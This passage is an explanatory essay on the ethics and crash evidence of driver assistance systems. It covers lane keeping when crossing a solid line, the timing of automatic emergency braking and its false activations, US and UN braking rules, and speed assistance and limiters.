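Sometimes the type of line is a poor guide to whether the car should leave its lane. Suppose a van has broken down on a two-lane road with a solid centre line, and the opposite lane is clear. If passing the van takes 40 metres in the opposite lane at 30 km/h, the car is there for nearly five seconds. An oncoming car at 90 km/h covers 120 metres in that time, so the driver needs to see about 160 metres of empty road, plus a margin, before she pulls out.

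If she can see that far, passing the van seems reasonable, and lane keeping assistance should not resist her. At 30 km/h it usually won't, because it doesn't operate at such a low speed. Scharber (2024), in *Estimating Effectiveness of Lane Keeping Assist Systems in Fatal Road Departure Crashes*, gives minimum operating speeds for these systems in US cars of model year 2023. They range from 28 to 47 mph, with a sales-weighted average of 36 mph (58 km/h). The problem arises on a faster road, where she sees the van from a long way off and moves out smoothly at 80 km/h without indicating. Because the line is solid, European law requires the car to steer back.

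A system that does the steering itself has a harder problem, because it has to choose the manoeuvre. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, worked through a similar case in simulation at Stanford University. An obstacle blocks the lane of a two-lane road with a shoulder. The car can stop, pass on the left through the oncoming lane, or pass on the right over the shoulder. Its controller looks a short way ahead and picks the steering that gives the lowest total cost. With no obstacle, that cost is

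J = C₁ Σ e(i)² + C₂ Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|

Here e(i) is the car's distance from its intended path at moment i, and δ(j) is the steering angle at moment j. The first term penalises straying from the middle of the lane, and the second penalises jerky steering. The weights C₁ and C₂ set how much each term counts.

Gerdes and Thornton then added the lane boundaries in two ways. When they made the boundaries constraints, meaning limits that no plan may break, the car stopped behind the obstacle and stayed there. That may be safest for that one car, but the driver makes no progress, and the stopped car adds to the obstruction for everyone behind. When they instead assigned a penalty to crossing a boundary, the car could drive around the obstacle. Avoiding collisions remained a constraint, so the car could use the oncoming lane only if no traffic was coming. The penalty can be low in a passing zone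 and stay high where the car cannot see far enough ahead, in which case the shoulder may be the better way around.

A designer who assigns penalty points to the car's actions can also answer a question from WardsAuto's *Autonomous Cars Will Need Ethics, Morals and NASCAR Mode*: how long should a self-driving car wait behind a stalled car before crossing the double yellow line? Suppose, for illustration, that crossing adds 6 points and each second of standing still adds half a point. Crossing is then worthwhile if the car would otherwise wait more than 12 seconds. If a delivery van is blocking the lane, the car should wait if the courier is already walking back, but cross if the van has broken down. Only the remaining wait counts toward the 12 seconds, though time already spent waiting can be evidence that the van is not about to move.

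The Stanford group also tried this on a real car. In her doctoral thesis, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, Thornton (2018) compared several designs of the steering controller on an obstructed two-lane road with a double yellow line. New Atlas' *Should autonomous vehicles be programmed to break the law?* describes the behaviours the team demonstrated. If the controller treats the line as a strict constraint, the car has to stop completely. If it only penalizes crossing the line, the car can cross as little as possible and squeeze past the obstacle, which Thornton called "very uncomfortable" for the passenger, or it can move well over and leave plenty of room.

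The car would be expected to squeeze past like this if its controller penalised every centimetre over the line but gave no value to the gap on the other side. The constraint against collisions doesn't help, because a gap of ten centimetres is not a collision. Such a gap is unpleasant next to an empty van and dangerous next to a cyclist. The controller therefore also needs a penalty for passing too close, and when the car is passing a person, that penalty should clearly outweigh the one for going an extra half metre over the line.

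### Breaking traffic law only to avoid a collision

In 2016 Gerdes and Thornton argued that human drivers treat most traffic laws as costs, and that automated cars might have to do the same to fit in with traffic. Gerdes has since taken a stricter view. With engineers at Ford, he proposed that an automated car should follow traffic law except where breaking it is necessary to avoid a collision. In the version that D'Amato and colleagues set out, the software may set a traffic rule aside only if all of these hold:

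- a collision is imminent
- the car cannot avoid it while obeying the rule
- obeying the rule would lead to greater harm
- the manoeuvre does not breach the duty of care that the car owes to any other road user.

The car's plan, which typically covers about the next ten seconds, must also end with the car driving legally again or in a safe state.

They take these conditions from the necessity defence in US law, which excuses breaking a rule when there is no other reasonable way to prevent a greater harm. Their main example is a pedestrian who steps out in front of a car on a road with a double yellow line, too close for the car to avoid them by braking alone. If the other lane is empty, the car should cross the line. If a vehicle is coming, the car should brake as hard as it can and stay in its lane, even though it will hit the pedestrian. In an interview published as Stanford HAI's *Designing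 Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), Gerdes explains that it would be wrong to involve someone who was obeying the law and had no part in the problem.

The car can stop behind the broken-down van, so no collision is imminent and the exception doesn't apply. Whether the car may pass depends on how the local law is worded. Where the law lets drivers cross the line to get round an obstruction, D'Amato and colleagues would let the software treat a double-parked vehicle as an obstruction and pass it when it is reasonably safe. Where the law plainly forbids crossing, the car has to wait.

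Many people will find that absurd, which is the main objection to the principle. Human drivers pass broken-down vans all the time, and Goodall remarks that nobody wants to sit behind a cyclist for miles because the car won't edge over the line. D'Amato and colleagues accept that strict compliance may reduce mobility somewhat, but they argue that a developer who thinks a rule is pointless should raise it with the regulators, since this is more open than letting each company choose which laws its cars follow. They add that if cars reliably obey the law, lawmakers can change how cars behave by changing the law.

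The strict principle is a good answer for a company deciding how millions of cars will behave, but it doesn't much help someone stuck behind the van. In an assisted car, however, that person is a driver with her hands near the wheel. The system can stop or ask her to take over, and she can decide to pass and take responsibility for it. The strict principle therefore has much smaller drawbacks in an assisted car than in a driverless one, provided the system doesn't resist her steering.

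Goodall imagines a harder case for the principle, in which a drunk man falls into the road in front of a driverless car that has no time to brake. The car could swerve across the double yellow line, but it would then hit another driverless car that is known to be empty. The rules of D'Amato and colleagues require it to stay in its lane, because they bar it from bringing any other road user or object into the conflict and count collisions without regard to severity. Gerdes defends the rules in the interview on the grounds that nobody can reliably predict how badly people will be hurt in a crash. That is usually true, but it hardly applies to an empty car. An exception for striking unoccupied property seems right here, although the software would have to establish with very high confidence that nobody was inside.

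### What the crash data show

The best recent evidence on whether these functions keep cars on the road comes from *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), a study by PARTS. PARTS is a partnership in which car makers and the US road safety agency, NHTSA, pool their data. The study matched equipment records for 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023 with police crash reports from 16 states.

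Nobody knows how far each of those cars travelled or on which roads, so PARTS could not calculate crashes per mile. It used a method called quasi-induced exposure instead. The analysts compared the number of crashes that lane keeping might prevent, in which a single car runs off the road, with the number that it should not affect, in which another car hits the vehicle from behind. Suppose cars without lane keeping have 100 road departures for every 1,000 times they are struck from behind, and cars with it have 95. The estimated reduction in road departures is then 5 per cent. A regression adjusts the result for the driver's age, the weather, the speed limit and other differences.

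These are the estimated reductions in road departures, with 95 per cent confidence intervals:

| Functions fitted | All crashes | Moderate or worse injury | Fatal or serious injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 2% (−0.5 to 4.7) | 5% (−0.7 to 9.4) | not significant |
| Warning and lane keeping | 5.3% (3.1 to 7.4) | 9.2% (5.1 to 13.2) | not significant |
| Warning, lane keeping and lane centring | 4.4% (1.3 to 7.4) | 10.6% (4.9 to 15.9) | 12% (0.9 to 21.2) |

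A lane departure warning alone has no clear effect on crashes, and steering has a modest one. The Highway Loss Data Institute, a research body funded by US insurers, expects 54 per cent of registered US vehicles to have lane departure warning by 2029, according to the National Safety Council. Many of those vehicles will also steer, but those that only warn the driver may prevent few crashes.

Scharber, who works at NHTSA, found a larger effect when she applied the same basic method to fatal crashes from 2016 to 2022. She estimated that models with lane keeping were 24 per cent less likely to be in a fatal road departure, with an interval of 2 to 42 per cent. She warns that these cars also tend to have other safety technology, such as automatic emergency braking, which may account for part of the difference. Even a small effect would be worth having, since 7,279 people died in such crashes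 in the United States in 2022.

The PARTS figures rest on far more crashes, but they will overstate the benefit of lane keeping if people with newer, better-equipped cars drive more in town. Cars get hit from behind mostly in traffic, and they run off the road more often in the countryside, where limits are higher.

Another problem lowers the estimates, because the data record whether a car left the factory with lane keeping but not whether the driver had left it on. PARTS cites earlier research showing that drivers use lane keeping less than the other functions it studied. If half of them had it switched off and those cars got no benefit, a measured reduction of 5.3 per cent would mean about 10.6 per cent for the drivers who kept it on. Annoying drivers into switching it off therefore reduces safety. Most of the benefit presumably comes from drivers who never meant to leave the lane, so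 a system that gives way when the driver clearly intends to leave should keep most of that benefit, and more drivers might leave the system on.

A follow-up, PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), looked for conditions in which lane functions might work less well. Cars with warning, lane keeping and lane centring turned up more often than expected in road departures with drivers aged 65 and over, and in those on roads with three lanes or with five or more. The result for wide roads is odd, because these functions ought to do best on big roads with clear markings. PARTS presents both findings as associations that need more research, and differences in who drives where could explain them.

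None of this measures the harm lane keeping might do by steering against the driver. PARTS looked for the effects of lane keeping only in crashes where a single car ran off the road. It left out sideswipes because police reports don't show which car left its lane first. If a correction pushed a car into a cyclist, as nearly happened to the journalist in BikeRadar's article, the crash would count as a pedestrian or cyclist collision, a category PARTS used only to assess emergency braking. To find such cases, investigators would need the car's record of when the system steered and when the driver steered against it.

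## When should the car act by itself to prevent a collision?

Emergency braking requires less guesswork about the driver's wishes than lane keeping, because drivers often mean to cross a line but hardly anyone means to hit the car in front. The uncertainty is mostly about whether an obstacle is really there and whether it will still be in the way two seconds later. The software has to decide while the car still has room to stop.

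### From detection to full braking

A radar, a camera or both track what is in front of the car and how fast the gap is closing. From these the software works out how long the car has:

time to collision = distance ÷ closing speed

A car doing 50 km/h towards a stationary one 28 metres away has about two seconds before impact. This time is the gap divided by the closing speed, so the formula predicts no collision when two cars travel at the same speed, however small the gap. A tailgater's car may therefore not start emergency braking until the car in front slows down, when there is very little room left.

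The software also has to predict paths. A pedestrian walking towards the kerb may look the same to the camera whether he is about to stop or will be in front of the car in a second.

The system steps up its response as a collision gets closer. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, the US rule of May 2024, describes the main functions. The system first gives a forward collision warning, usually a light with a sound or vibration, to make the driver react at once. If she does nothing, the car brakes by itself, and many systems brake partially before braking fully. If she brakes too gently, the car adds the extra force needed.

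### The last moment to brake

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, towards a stationary car, and its brakes can take off 8 metres per second every second, which is hard braking on a dry road. To stop, it needs

braking distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) = 13.9² ÷ 16 ≈ 12 metres

Full braking can still avoid the impact until the car is 12 metres away, when the time to collision is 0.87 seconds. This ignores the fraction of a second that brakes take to build up pressure. If the car starts braking t seconds later, it hits at a speed of √(2 × deceleration × initial speed × t).

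| Delay after the last moment | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| None | 0 km/h |
| 0.1 seconds | 17 km/h |
| 0.25 seconds | 27 km/h |
| 0.5 seconds | 38 km/h |
| 0.87 seconds or more | 50 km/h |

If a car has just enough room to stop, the first tenth of a second of delay in braking adds the most to its impact speed. A braking car loses much of its speed in the last few metres before it stops, and a car that brakes late hits the obstacle before it can cover them.

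The car should warn the driver early enough for her to brake in time. *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (eCFR) sets out the US test procedure, in which the brake pedal goes down one second after the warning in tests that simulate a braking driver. A driver who takes that long needs the warning at 26 metres, nearly two seconds before the car would hit, because at 12 metres the car would hit before she could brake. If she is warned at 26 metres but takes a second and a half, and the car doesn't brake by itself, she hits at 38 km/h. If the car warns her at 26 metres and brakes at 12, she gets the first chance to act, and the car still stops in time if she doesn't.

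Partial braking gives the software a little more time to check whether an obstacle is real. If the car starts braking gently 16 metres from the obstacle, at 3 metres per second squared for half a second, it slows to 45 km/h and then needs less than 10 metres to stop. If the obstacle turns out to be a shadow, the car has lost 5 km/h and the driver may be annoyed.

The last moment to brake also depends on the road. On a wet surface that allows only 5 metres per second squared of braking, the car needs 19 metres to stop, and a system that waited until it was 12 metres away would crash at 31 km/h. The US tests take place on dry, smooth pavement, with no rain or fog.

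Higher speed also makes the decision harder because the car has to brake earlier, while the time a driver needs to steer around something barely changes. At 100 km/h, the last moment to brake comes 1.7 seconds before impact, twice as early as at 50 km/h. Moving two metres sideways at 5 metres per second squared takes about 0.9 seconds at either speed. The last chances to brake and to steer therefore come at about the same time at 50 km/h, but at 100 km/h the car has to brake while an alert driver still has most of a second left to start steering. A driver who likes to change lanes late will find that the car keeps braking for vehicles she intended to steer around.

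### Braking for nothing

The earlier a system brakes, the less it knows. One way to set the threshold is to compare expected harms, and brake when

probability of a collision × harm that braking would prevent > probability of a false alarm × harm of a needless stop

Suppose a needless stop does, on average, a fiftieth of the harm that braking prevents when a pedestrian really is in the way. Braking is then worthwhile once the probability of a collision passes about 2 per cent. But at that threshold, about 49 stops in 50 would be needless, and drivers would soon want to switch the system off, which this calculation doesn't take into account.

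Some documented cases of needless braking have been severe. Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article in a magazine for truck drivers, reports that the agency opened an investigation into certain Freightliner trucks in May 2023, after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle in the road. Some of the trucks stopped completely in a travel lane. The investigation was still open in late 2026. Truckers have told regulators about systems that braked for the shadow of an overpass or for a guardrail on a bend. Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates*, an opinion piece, describes one driver's account of a false activation that jackknifed her truck on a snowy Michigan highway.

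Trucks handle very differently from cars, and 18 complaints don't show how often the fault occurs, but cars have the same fault. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), a November reply to carmakers with the same title as the rule, mentions several defect investigations into false activations, as well as recalls by manufacturers. One recall notice warned that unexpected braking could raise the risk of a rear-end crash.

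The carmakers had asked NHTSA to soften the rule, which requires a car to stop without touching the target in every track test. Their trade body, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, argued that such a strict standard would lead manufacturers to make their systems too sensitive. In its simulation of one test, where an obstruction hides the pedestrian until late, the car had 0.35 seconds to respond, and no driver behind could react that quickly. Volkswagen added that pedestrians often change course by themselves, so a car that brakes early will sometimes brake for someone who was about to stop.

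NHTSA called these fears speculative because the carmakers had no data showing that false activations would increase, but NHTSA had no data showing that they wouldn't. It conceded that nobody could quantify how often current systems brake falsely, and it assumed in its analysis that the rate would stay the same.

NHTSA's better reply was that the rule's benefits were 17 to 21 times its costs, so extra crashes from behind would have to cancel more than nine-tenths of the benefit before the rule did more harm than good. This is a strong argument for emergency braking, but a weaker one against Toyota and Volkswagen's proposal to keep the braking and allow contact in the tests at up to 10 km/h. Judging that proposal requires knowing how much safety the last 10 km/h of braking adds. For pedestrians, NHTSA estimated that allowing such contact would mean one more death, 34 more moderate or serious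 injuries and 2,192 more minor ones each year, which it valued at $179 million, or 4.9 per cent of the rule's benefit to pedestrians. Contact with other cars would add to that harm, though NHTSA couldn't say precisely how much. The looser standard would be better if needless stops caused by the stricter one did more harm than this, but at present nobody knows whether they would.

The rule limits false activations through two track tests. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those laid across road trenches, and automatic braking may not add 0.25 g or more (about 2.5 metres per second squared) to the driver's own braking. NHTSA admits that two tests can't cover everything and relies on its power to order recalls for the rest. The Alliance thinks this is unfair and compares false activations to the injuries from early, overpowered airbags, which NHTSA dealt with by changing the rule.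 NHTSA answers that those airbags hurt people by doing what the old rule required, whereas no rule requires a car to brake needlessly. It seems right that a test track can't reproduce every shadow and guardrail, but a recall comes only after cars have braked needlessly on real roads.

### A car close behind

A needless stop is more dangerous to the driver behind than a justified one. An attentive driver looks past the car in front, so she is already slowing down when it brakes for a queue or a child near the road. If it brakes for a shadow, its brake lights are her first warning.

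Suppose two cars are doing 50 km/h, with the second one second behind the first. The first car brakes, and the second driver takes a second and a half to react, then brakes equally hard. She hits the stopped car at 38 km/h. At 130 km/h, she hits the first car while it is still moving, going 43 km/h faster than it is. If she had left a two-second gap, she would have stopped in time at either speed. Automatic emergency braking in her own car would also help, since it reacts faster than she does, and NHTSA expects the danger to shrink as nearly all cars come to have it.

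When a real vehicle is in the way, braking rarely makes things worse for the driver behind, because a car that doesn't brake will hit the vehicle ahead and stop even more abruptly. Avoiding a collision conflicts with protecting the driver behind mainly when the obstacle is light, such as a pedestrian, a dog or a hay bale. Hitting it would barely slow the car, so the driver behind would be safer if the car in front didn't brake.

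Goodall (2017), in *Risk Management*, a lecture on the ethics of engineering, asks whether a car could brake better than today's drivers while also taking account of the vehicle behind. He calls this problem "considerate braking". He starts with Google's self-driving cars, which had 12 crashes in the 19 months before February 2016. In seven of them, another vehicle hit the Google car from behind. Goodall suggests that this rate may be normal for the suburban streets where Google was testing, that other drivers may have been staring at the sensors, or that the cars may not have slowed down the way people expect.

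A car can often avoid hitting a pedestrian without being hit from behind if it brakes earlier and more gently. Suppose two cars are travelling at 50 km/h, one second apart, with a pedestrian in the road. If the first car waits until it is 12 metres away and brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it spares the pedestrian, but the second car hits it at 38 km/h. If it starts at 24 metres, it can stop in time with half the braking force. The second driver, reacting as slowly as before but then braking hard, stays at least about five metres behind. The drawback is that the first car has to decide to brake 1.7 seconds before impact instead of 0.87, when the pedestrian might still step back. But a false alarm is less dangerous at half force than at full force, so braking early and gently seems better whenever the sensors detect a car close behind.

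Sometimes the pedestrian appears too late for that. Goodall points out that a driver who follows too closely is morally blameworthy, and it seems fairer for her to bear the risk than for the pedestrian to. But her fault shouldn't count for much. A broken neck is too severe a penalty for following one second behind, and the software can't distinguish a habitual tailgater from a driver who has just lost her gap because another car pulled into it. Her passengers and the people in the back of the car she hits also did nothing wrong.

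How easily each person gets hurt is a better guide than fault, though both usually lead to the same decision. NHTSA estimates that a pedestrian struck at no more than 5 mph has a 75 per cent chance of a minor injury, 4 per cent of a moderate one and 1 per cent of something worse. In a rear-end crash with a speed difference of 10 mph, the chance is about 22 per cent for a minor injury and 0.9 per cent for a moderate one, although NHTSA warns that its figures for low-speed rear-end crashes are rough. A car should therefore brake as hard as it must to avoid hitting a person, whoever is behind. For a hay bale, it should brake only as hard as the driver behind can safely respond to, which is consistent with the verdict of the Andersons' ethicist in GenEth's fourth driving case.

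Goodall also considers a car that speeds up or swerves to escape a vehicle coming up behind it. He notes that swerving may create new harm.

### Effectiveness by day and by night

The PARTS study behind the lane keeping figures also measured automatic emergency braking, which did far better. It estimated that the braking reduces crashes by 49 per cent when a car runs into the one ahead. The estimate was 46 per cent for the oldest cars in the study and 52 per cent for the newest. The estimated reduction was only 9 per cent for crashes in which the front of the car hits a pedestrian, a cyclist or someone else outside a vehicle.

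The method has a weakness here, because emergency braking might affect the crashes from behind that PARTS used for comparison. Suppose it prevented 40 per cent of front-to-rear crashes but made cars 20 per cent more likely to be struck from behind. The ratio of the two would fall from 1 to 0.6 ÷ 1.2, or 0.5, and the study would report a 50 per cent reduction. The estimate could therefore overstate the benefit by counting harm to following drivers as part of it.

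Older estimates from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund, are similar to those of PARTS for cars and better for pedestrians. NHTSA cites the Institute's estimates as a 50 per cent reduction in front-to-rear crashes and a 25 to 27 per cent reduction in pedestrian crashes. For the pedestrian estimate, Jessica Cicchino of the Institute compared cars that had the system with the same models without it, first by crashes per insured vehicle and then by a method like that of PARTS. PARTS also counted cyclists, whom many early systems couldn't detect, and this may explain part of the gap between the two pedestrian estimates.

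Cicchino found no evidence that the systems worked in the dark on roads without street lights. Because 77 per cent of pedestrian deaths in the United States happen in the dark, a system that prevents a quarter of pedestrian crashes could still prevent few of the deaths.

Newer cars do better in tests, but mostly on the easier problems. The share of vehicles that avoided a stationary car on every run of the Institute's 70 km/h test rose from 10 per cent for the 2023 model year to 56 per cent for 2024. However, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* (NHTSA, November 2026) reports that in preliminary tests, 2025 models still had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light.

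### The American and UN rules

The US rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, requires automatic braking in cars and light trucks. The braking must work between 10 and 145 km/h for vehicles ahead and between 10 and 73 km/h for pedestrians. In track tests, the car must stop without hitting a stationary vehicle from up to 80 km/h with no help from the driver, and from up to 100 km/h when the driver also brakes. It must also avoid pedestrians in daylight and in darkness. NHTSA expects the rule to save at least 362 lives a year, based on modelling and test results rather than counted crashes.

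Manufacturers have until September 2029 to comply, unless NHTSA adopts its proposal of 24 November 2026 to move the date to September 2031. NHTSA says the technology has not advanced as fast as it expected, and it is asking for data on false activations. The Alliance has challenged the rule in court. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the court put the case on hold in February 2025 at the government's request, and that it was still on hold in April 2026. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which called the delay unnecessary and dangerous. About 90 per cent of new light vehicles already had some form of emergency braking in 2022, so the delay mostly affects how well the systems must work, particularly at night.

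Europe and many other countries follow UN Regulation 152, which has been in force since January 2020 according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152*. A 2021 supplement improved the assessment of false reactions, and GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 152* lists two later series of amendments, each with its own supplements. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's consultation draft, *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026), reproduces the second series as an appendix.

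UNECE Regulation 152 lets the driver override automatic braking at any time by a deliberate action, such as steering or pressing the accelerator to the floor. This helps a driver who has to clear a level crossing, or who sees a gap that the software can't detect. But a driver who panics may also floor the accelerator by mistake, which can cancel the braking when she needs it most. Steering is a safer signal of intent, because people seldom steer round an obstacle by mistake.

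The US standard sets no requirement on momentary override. Its tests begin with the driver releasing the accelerator, unless cruise control is on, so a car that lets a firm press on the pedal override the braking could still pass. The standard does bar manufacturers from providing an off switch, except in police vehicles, and NHTSA refused carmakers' request for one. The system may deactivate in low-range four-wheel drive, in tow mode, or when another function would interfere with it, but it must normally come back on the next time the car starts. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2026) describes a narrower UN proposal to require at least two deliberate actions to turn off stability control when doing so also turns off emergency braking.

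It is sensible to let drivers override the system but not switch it off, because they usually override it in response to something they have just seen, and they can't know at the start of a journey what will step into the road. But banning the off switch removes the usual remedy for a car that keeps braking for no reason, so the missing data on false activations matters more.

### People, property and the choice of victims

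In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry published twenty rules for automated and connected driving. When harm is unavoidable, the commission wants the software to accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. The rules forbid choosing between victims by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. They also forbid offsetting one victim against another, although they say that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries in general may be justifiable. Under the rules, people who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who have no part in them. The commission thought a real dilemma between one life and another depends too much on the situation for anyone to program the answer in advance.

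The commission had partly automated cars in mind as well as driverless ones, but a system that only brakes will seldom face such a dilemma. If two people are in its path, braking helps both, and the system can't steer into one to spare the other. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich has argued that even driverless cars will rarely have to choose who gets hurt, because a car going slowly enough to make a meaningful choice can usually avoid the crash, and one going too fast to avoid it probably lacks the control to choose.

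Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues that trolley cases are useful even if they never happen, just as the gas laws are useful although no gas is ideal, because they isolate what matters morally. In one of his examples, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. The car can brake, in which case the motorcyclist will kill several people, or it can accelerate into him, killing him but saving them. Keeling thinks it is permissible for the car to brake. If he is right, minimising harm can't be all that matters, and there is a moral difference between doing harm and allowing it. This supports limiting an assistance system to braking, even though a more aggressive manoeuvre would save more people in rare cases.

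The rule on property applies to automatic braking. It implies that a car should not brake hard for a deer or a cardboard box if braking would endanger the people behind and hitting it wouldn't hurt the car's occupants. A large deer might well hurt them, so the software must be able to identify, at least roughly, what the car is about to hit.

The rule on personal traits matters even though no braking system takes a pedestrian's age into account, because a system can treat people unequally without anyone intending it. If its camera recognises adults at 40 metres and children only at 25, it will brake later for children. The US standard specifies a child mannequin as well as an adult one, which should catch the crudest failures of this kind, but it has no mannequin in a wheelchair. Surveys of whom people would rather save do not give designers a reason to make systems consider age. In *Grounding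 Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) discuss the Moral Machine, a website that collected more than 30 million answers to such questions. They argue that a summary of what people prefer can't by itself show what is right, since it would pass people's prejudices on to the cars.

The ban on offsetting victims is the hardest rule to reconcile with emergency braking. Whoever sets the braking threshold accepts some injuries from needless stops to prevent injuries to pedestrians, and over millions of cars both numbers will be well above zero. The commission allows programming that reduces injuries in general, which presumably covers this tradeoff because nobody knows in advance who will be in front of the car or behind it. The allowance is harder to apply once the sensors have detected a particular pedestrian and a particular car close behind.

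## Should the car hold the driver to the speed limit?

Emergency braking works better if the car was not already going too fast. Suppose a child runs onto the street 26 metres ahead of a car doing 50 km/h, and the driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The car stops just short of the child. If it had been doing 60 km/h, it would still be moving at 41 km/h when it reached the child.

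The faster car does so much worse for two reasons. It travels nearly 17 metres before its driver touches the brake, against 14 for the slower one. Its energy of motion, which rises with the square of speed, is also 44 per cent greater. Over a five-kilometre trip, the extra 10 km/h saves the driver one minute. A driver's choice of speed is not a private matter, because the child bears much of the risk.

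### How crash risk rises with speed

Göran Nilsson, a Swedish road safety researcher, proposed the usual formula in the early 1980s. It is called the power model:

crashes after ÷ crashes before = (average speed after ÷ average speed before)ⁿ

The exponent n is higher for more serious crashes. Nilsson used 4 for fatal crashes, and *Drivers’ behavior confronting fixed and point-to-point speed enforcement camera*, a simulation study, uses 3 for fatal and serious injuries together. If average traffic speed falls by 5 per cent, from 80 km/h to 76 km/h, each car's kinetic energy falls by about 10 per cent. The model predicts 14 per cent fewer fatal and serious injuries and 19 per cent fewer fatal crashes.

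According to this formula, a 5 per cent cut has the same effect whether traffic starts at 40 km/h or 120. The engineer Ezra Hauer found that implausible, as *Investigating speed-safety association* reports, and argued for an exponential model, in which each km/h changes the risk by a fixed percentage:

crashes after ÷ crashes before = e^(β × change in speed)

If β is set so that both models predict the 14 per cent reduction at 80 km/h, the exponential model predicts a reduction of only 7 per cent from the same proportional cut in speed at 40 km/h, and 21 per cent at 120 km/h. Rune Elvik's 2009 review, *The power model of the relationship between speed and road safety*, drew on 526 estimates from 115 studies and also found smaller effects in towns than on rural roads, so it used a separate version of the power model for each. *Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety*,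 a 2019 review by Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues, found that both models fit the newer data very well. It also found that the relationship is the same for an individual driver as for the average speed of traffic, which is relevant to speed assistance because it slows one car at a time.

Comparing different roads can hide the link between higher speeds and more crashes, because fast roads are often better built. In a study of English rural roads, higher average speeds at first seemed to go with fewer crashes, but when the researchers compared similar roads, higher speeds went with more crashes.

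### What the European rules require

Intelligent speed assistance has to determine the speed limit before it can respond to the driver's speed. The European Commission considers a camera combined with satellite positioning and an up-to-date digital map the most reliable way to do this. It gives numerical road signs precedence over any limit stored in the car.

Besides displaying the speed limit, the car needs only one of the permitted kinds of feedback. Manufacturers can therefore comply with the law by building a car that only flashes and beeps or one that slows down.

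Where the car does control its speed, the driver can suspend the control by pressing firmly on the accelerator. It resumes when the car slows to the limit, when she takes her foot off the pedal for more than six seconds, or when the limit falls, so on a long motorway stretch one press may suspend it until the exit. She can also switch off the whole system, or just the warnings, until the car is next started. Turning the system back on before then must take no more steps than turning it off. A manufacturer may also add a button that silences a single warning.

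To be approved, the system must identify the correct speed limit for at least 90 per cent of the distance on a test drive of about 400 km, and for at least 80 per cent of the distance on each of three types of road: urban, rural, and motorway or dual carriageway. At least 15 per cent of the drive must be in the dark. The manufacturer and the testers agree on the route beforehand, and it may not be extreme. After passing a sign, the system has two seconds to work out the new limit, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres.

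The test leaves out limits that depend on the weather, the time of day or whether the car is towing a trailer, which are some of the hardest cases. France, for example, lowers its motorway limit in the rain, and a system that doesn't adjust for this can still pass. If the system can only estimate the limit, the display must show a question mark beside the number.

The Commission also required manufacturers to report how much people drive with the assistance switched off and how often they override it. It planned to compare the kinds of feedback by the end of 2025. These figures can show which kind drivers tolerate, but not how many crashes each kind prevents.

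### Measured speeds and modelled lives

In 2000 and 2001, András Várhelyi and colleagues ran a road trial in Lund, Sweden. They fitted 284 vehicles with an accelerator that resisted the driver's foot at the speed limit but gave way if pressed harder. Drivers kept to the limits considerably more often, their average speeds fell, and their journeys took no longer. The trial was too small to show directly whether the device reduces deaths.

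To estimate lives saved, researchers typically take the speeds from a trial, assume that every car has the system, and use something like the power model to convert the lower speeds into fewer crashes. *Need for speed?* (Petersen and Lippert-Rasmussen, 2023) cites estimates that a limiter drivers could not override would prevent 25 to 50 per cent of fatal crashes if every vehicle had one. It also cites findings that such a limiter would be three to ten times as effective as a system that only gives advice. No country has fitted these limiters to every car, so nobody has observed either effect.

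The two Danish philosophers convert the percentages into 7,500 to 15,000 lives saved a year in the European Union, assuming about 30,000 road deaths a year. The 30,000 looks too high. *Anioł stróż z przyciskiem „off”. Dlaczego kierowcy wyłączają asystenta prędkości?* (2026), an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, puts the 2019 toll at about 500 a week, or 26,000 a year. With that figure, the saving would be 6,500 to 13,000 lives a year, which is still very large.

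The article's figure comes from the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group. The Council also cites an estimate that speed assistance could eventually cut deaths by 20 per cent, even if drivers can override it. This is also a projection, and it depends on drivers leaving the system on. The Council has also said that slowing average traffic by 1 km/h would save 2,100 lives a year. That is about 8 per cent of 26,000, and the power model gives almost the same percentage for fatal crashes when traffic slows from 50 km/h to 49.

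British figures are even harder to attribute to speed assistance because they combine the effects of up to 19 new safety technologies, including emergency braking and stronger bodywork. The UK government's *Mandating vehicle safety technologies in GB type approval* (2026) cites a study in which these technologies together prevent more than 758,000 collisions and 65,000 casualties over 15 years.

### The case for a limiter without an override

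The philosopher Jilles Smids argued in 2018 that cars should have speed limiters because they would greatly reduce the number of people killed and injured. Petersen and Lippert-Rasmussen reach a similar conclusion by a different route, which they hope people with very different moral theories can accept. They argue that the state ought to regulate the design of a product when four conditions hold:

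1. Regulation would significantly reduce the harm that users do to others by using the product illegally, without causing comparable harm through people's lawful behaviour.
2. That use ought to be illegal.
3. No significant lawful use becomes impossible.
4. No other feasible and more efficient method would prevent the harm.

To show how little they are assuming, the philosophers imagine a cheap computer that stops an assault rifle from firing at innocent people but still lets its owner shoot in self-defence. They think that if this computer existed, the state should ban rifles without it. Some owners would never fire illegally but would still like to be able to, and that wish seems to count for very little against other people's lives. The philosophers accept that speeding is much less likely to kill than shooting at someone, but they consider it the more urgent problem for regulators because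 drivers speed all the time.

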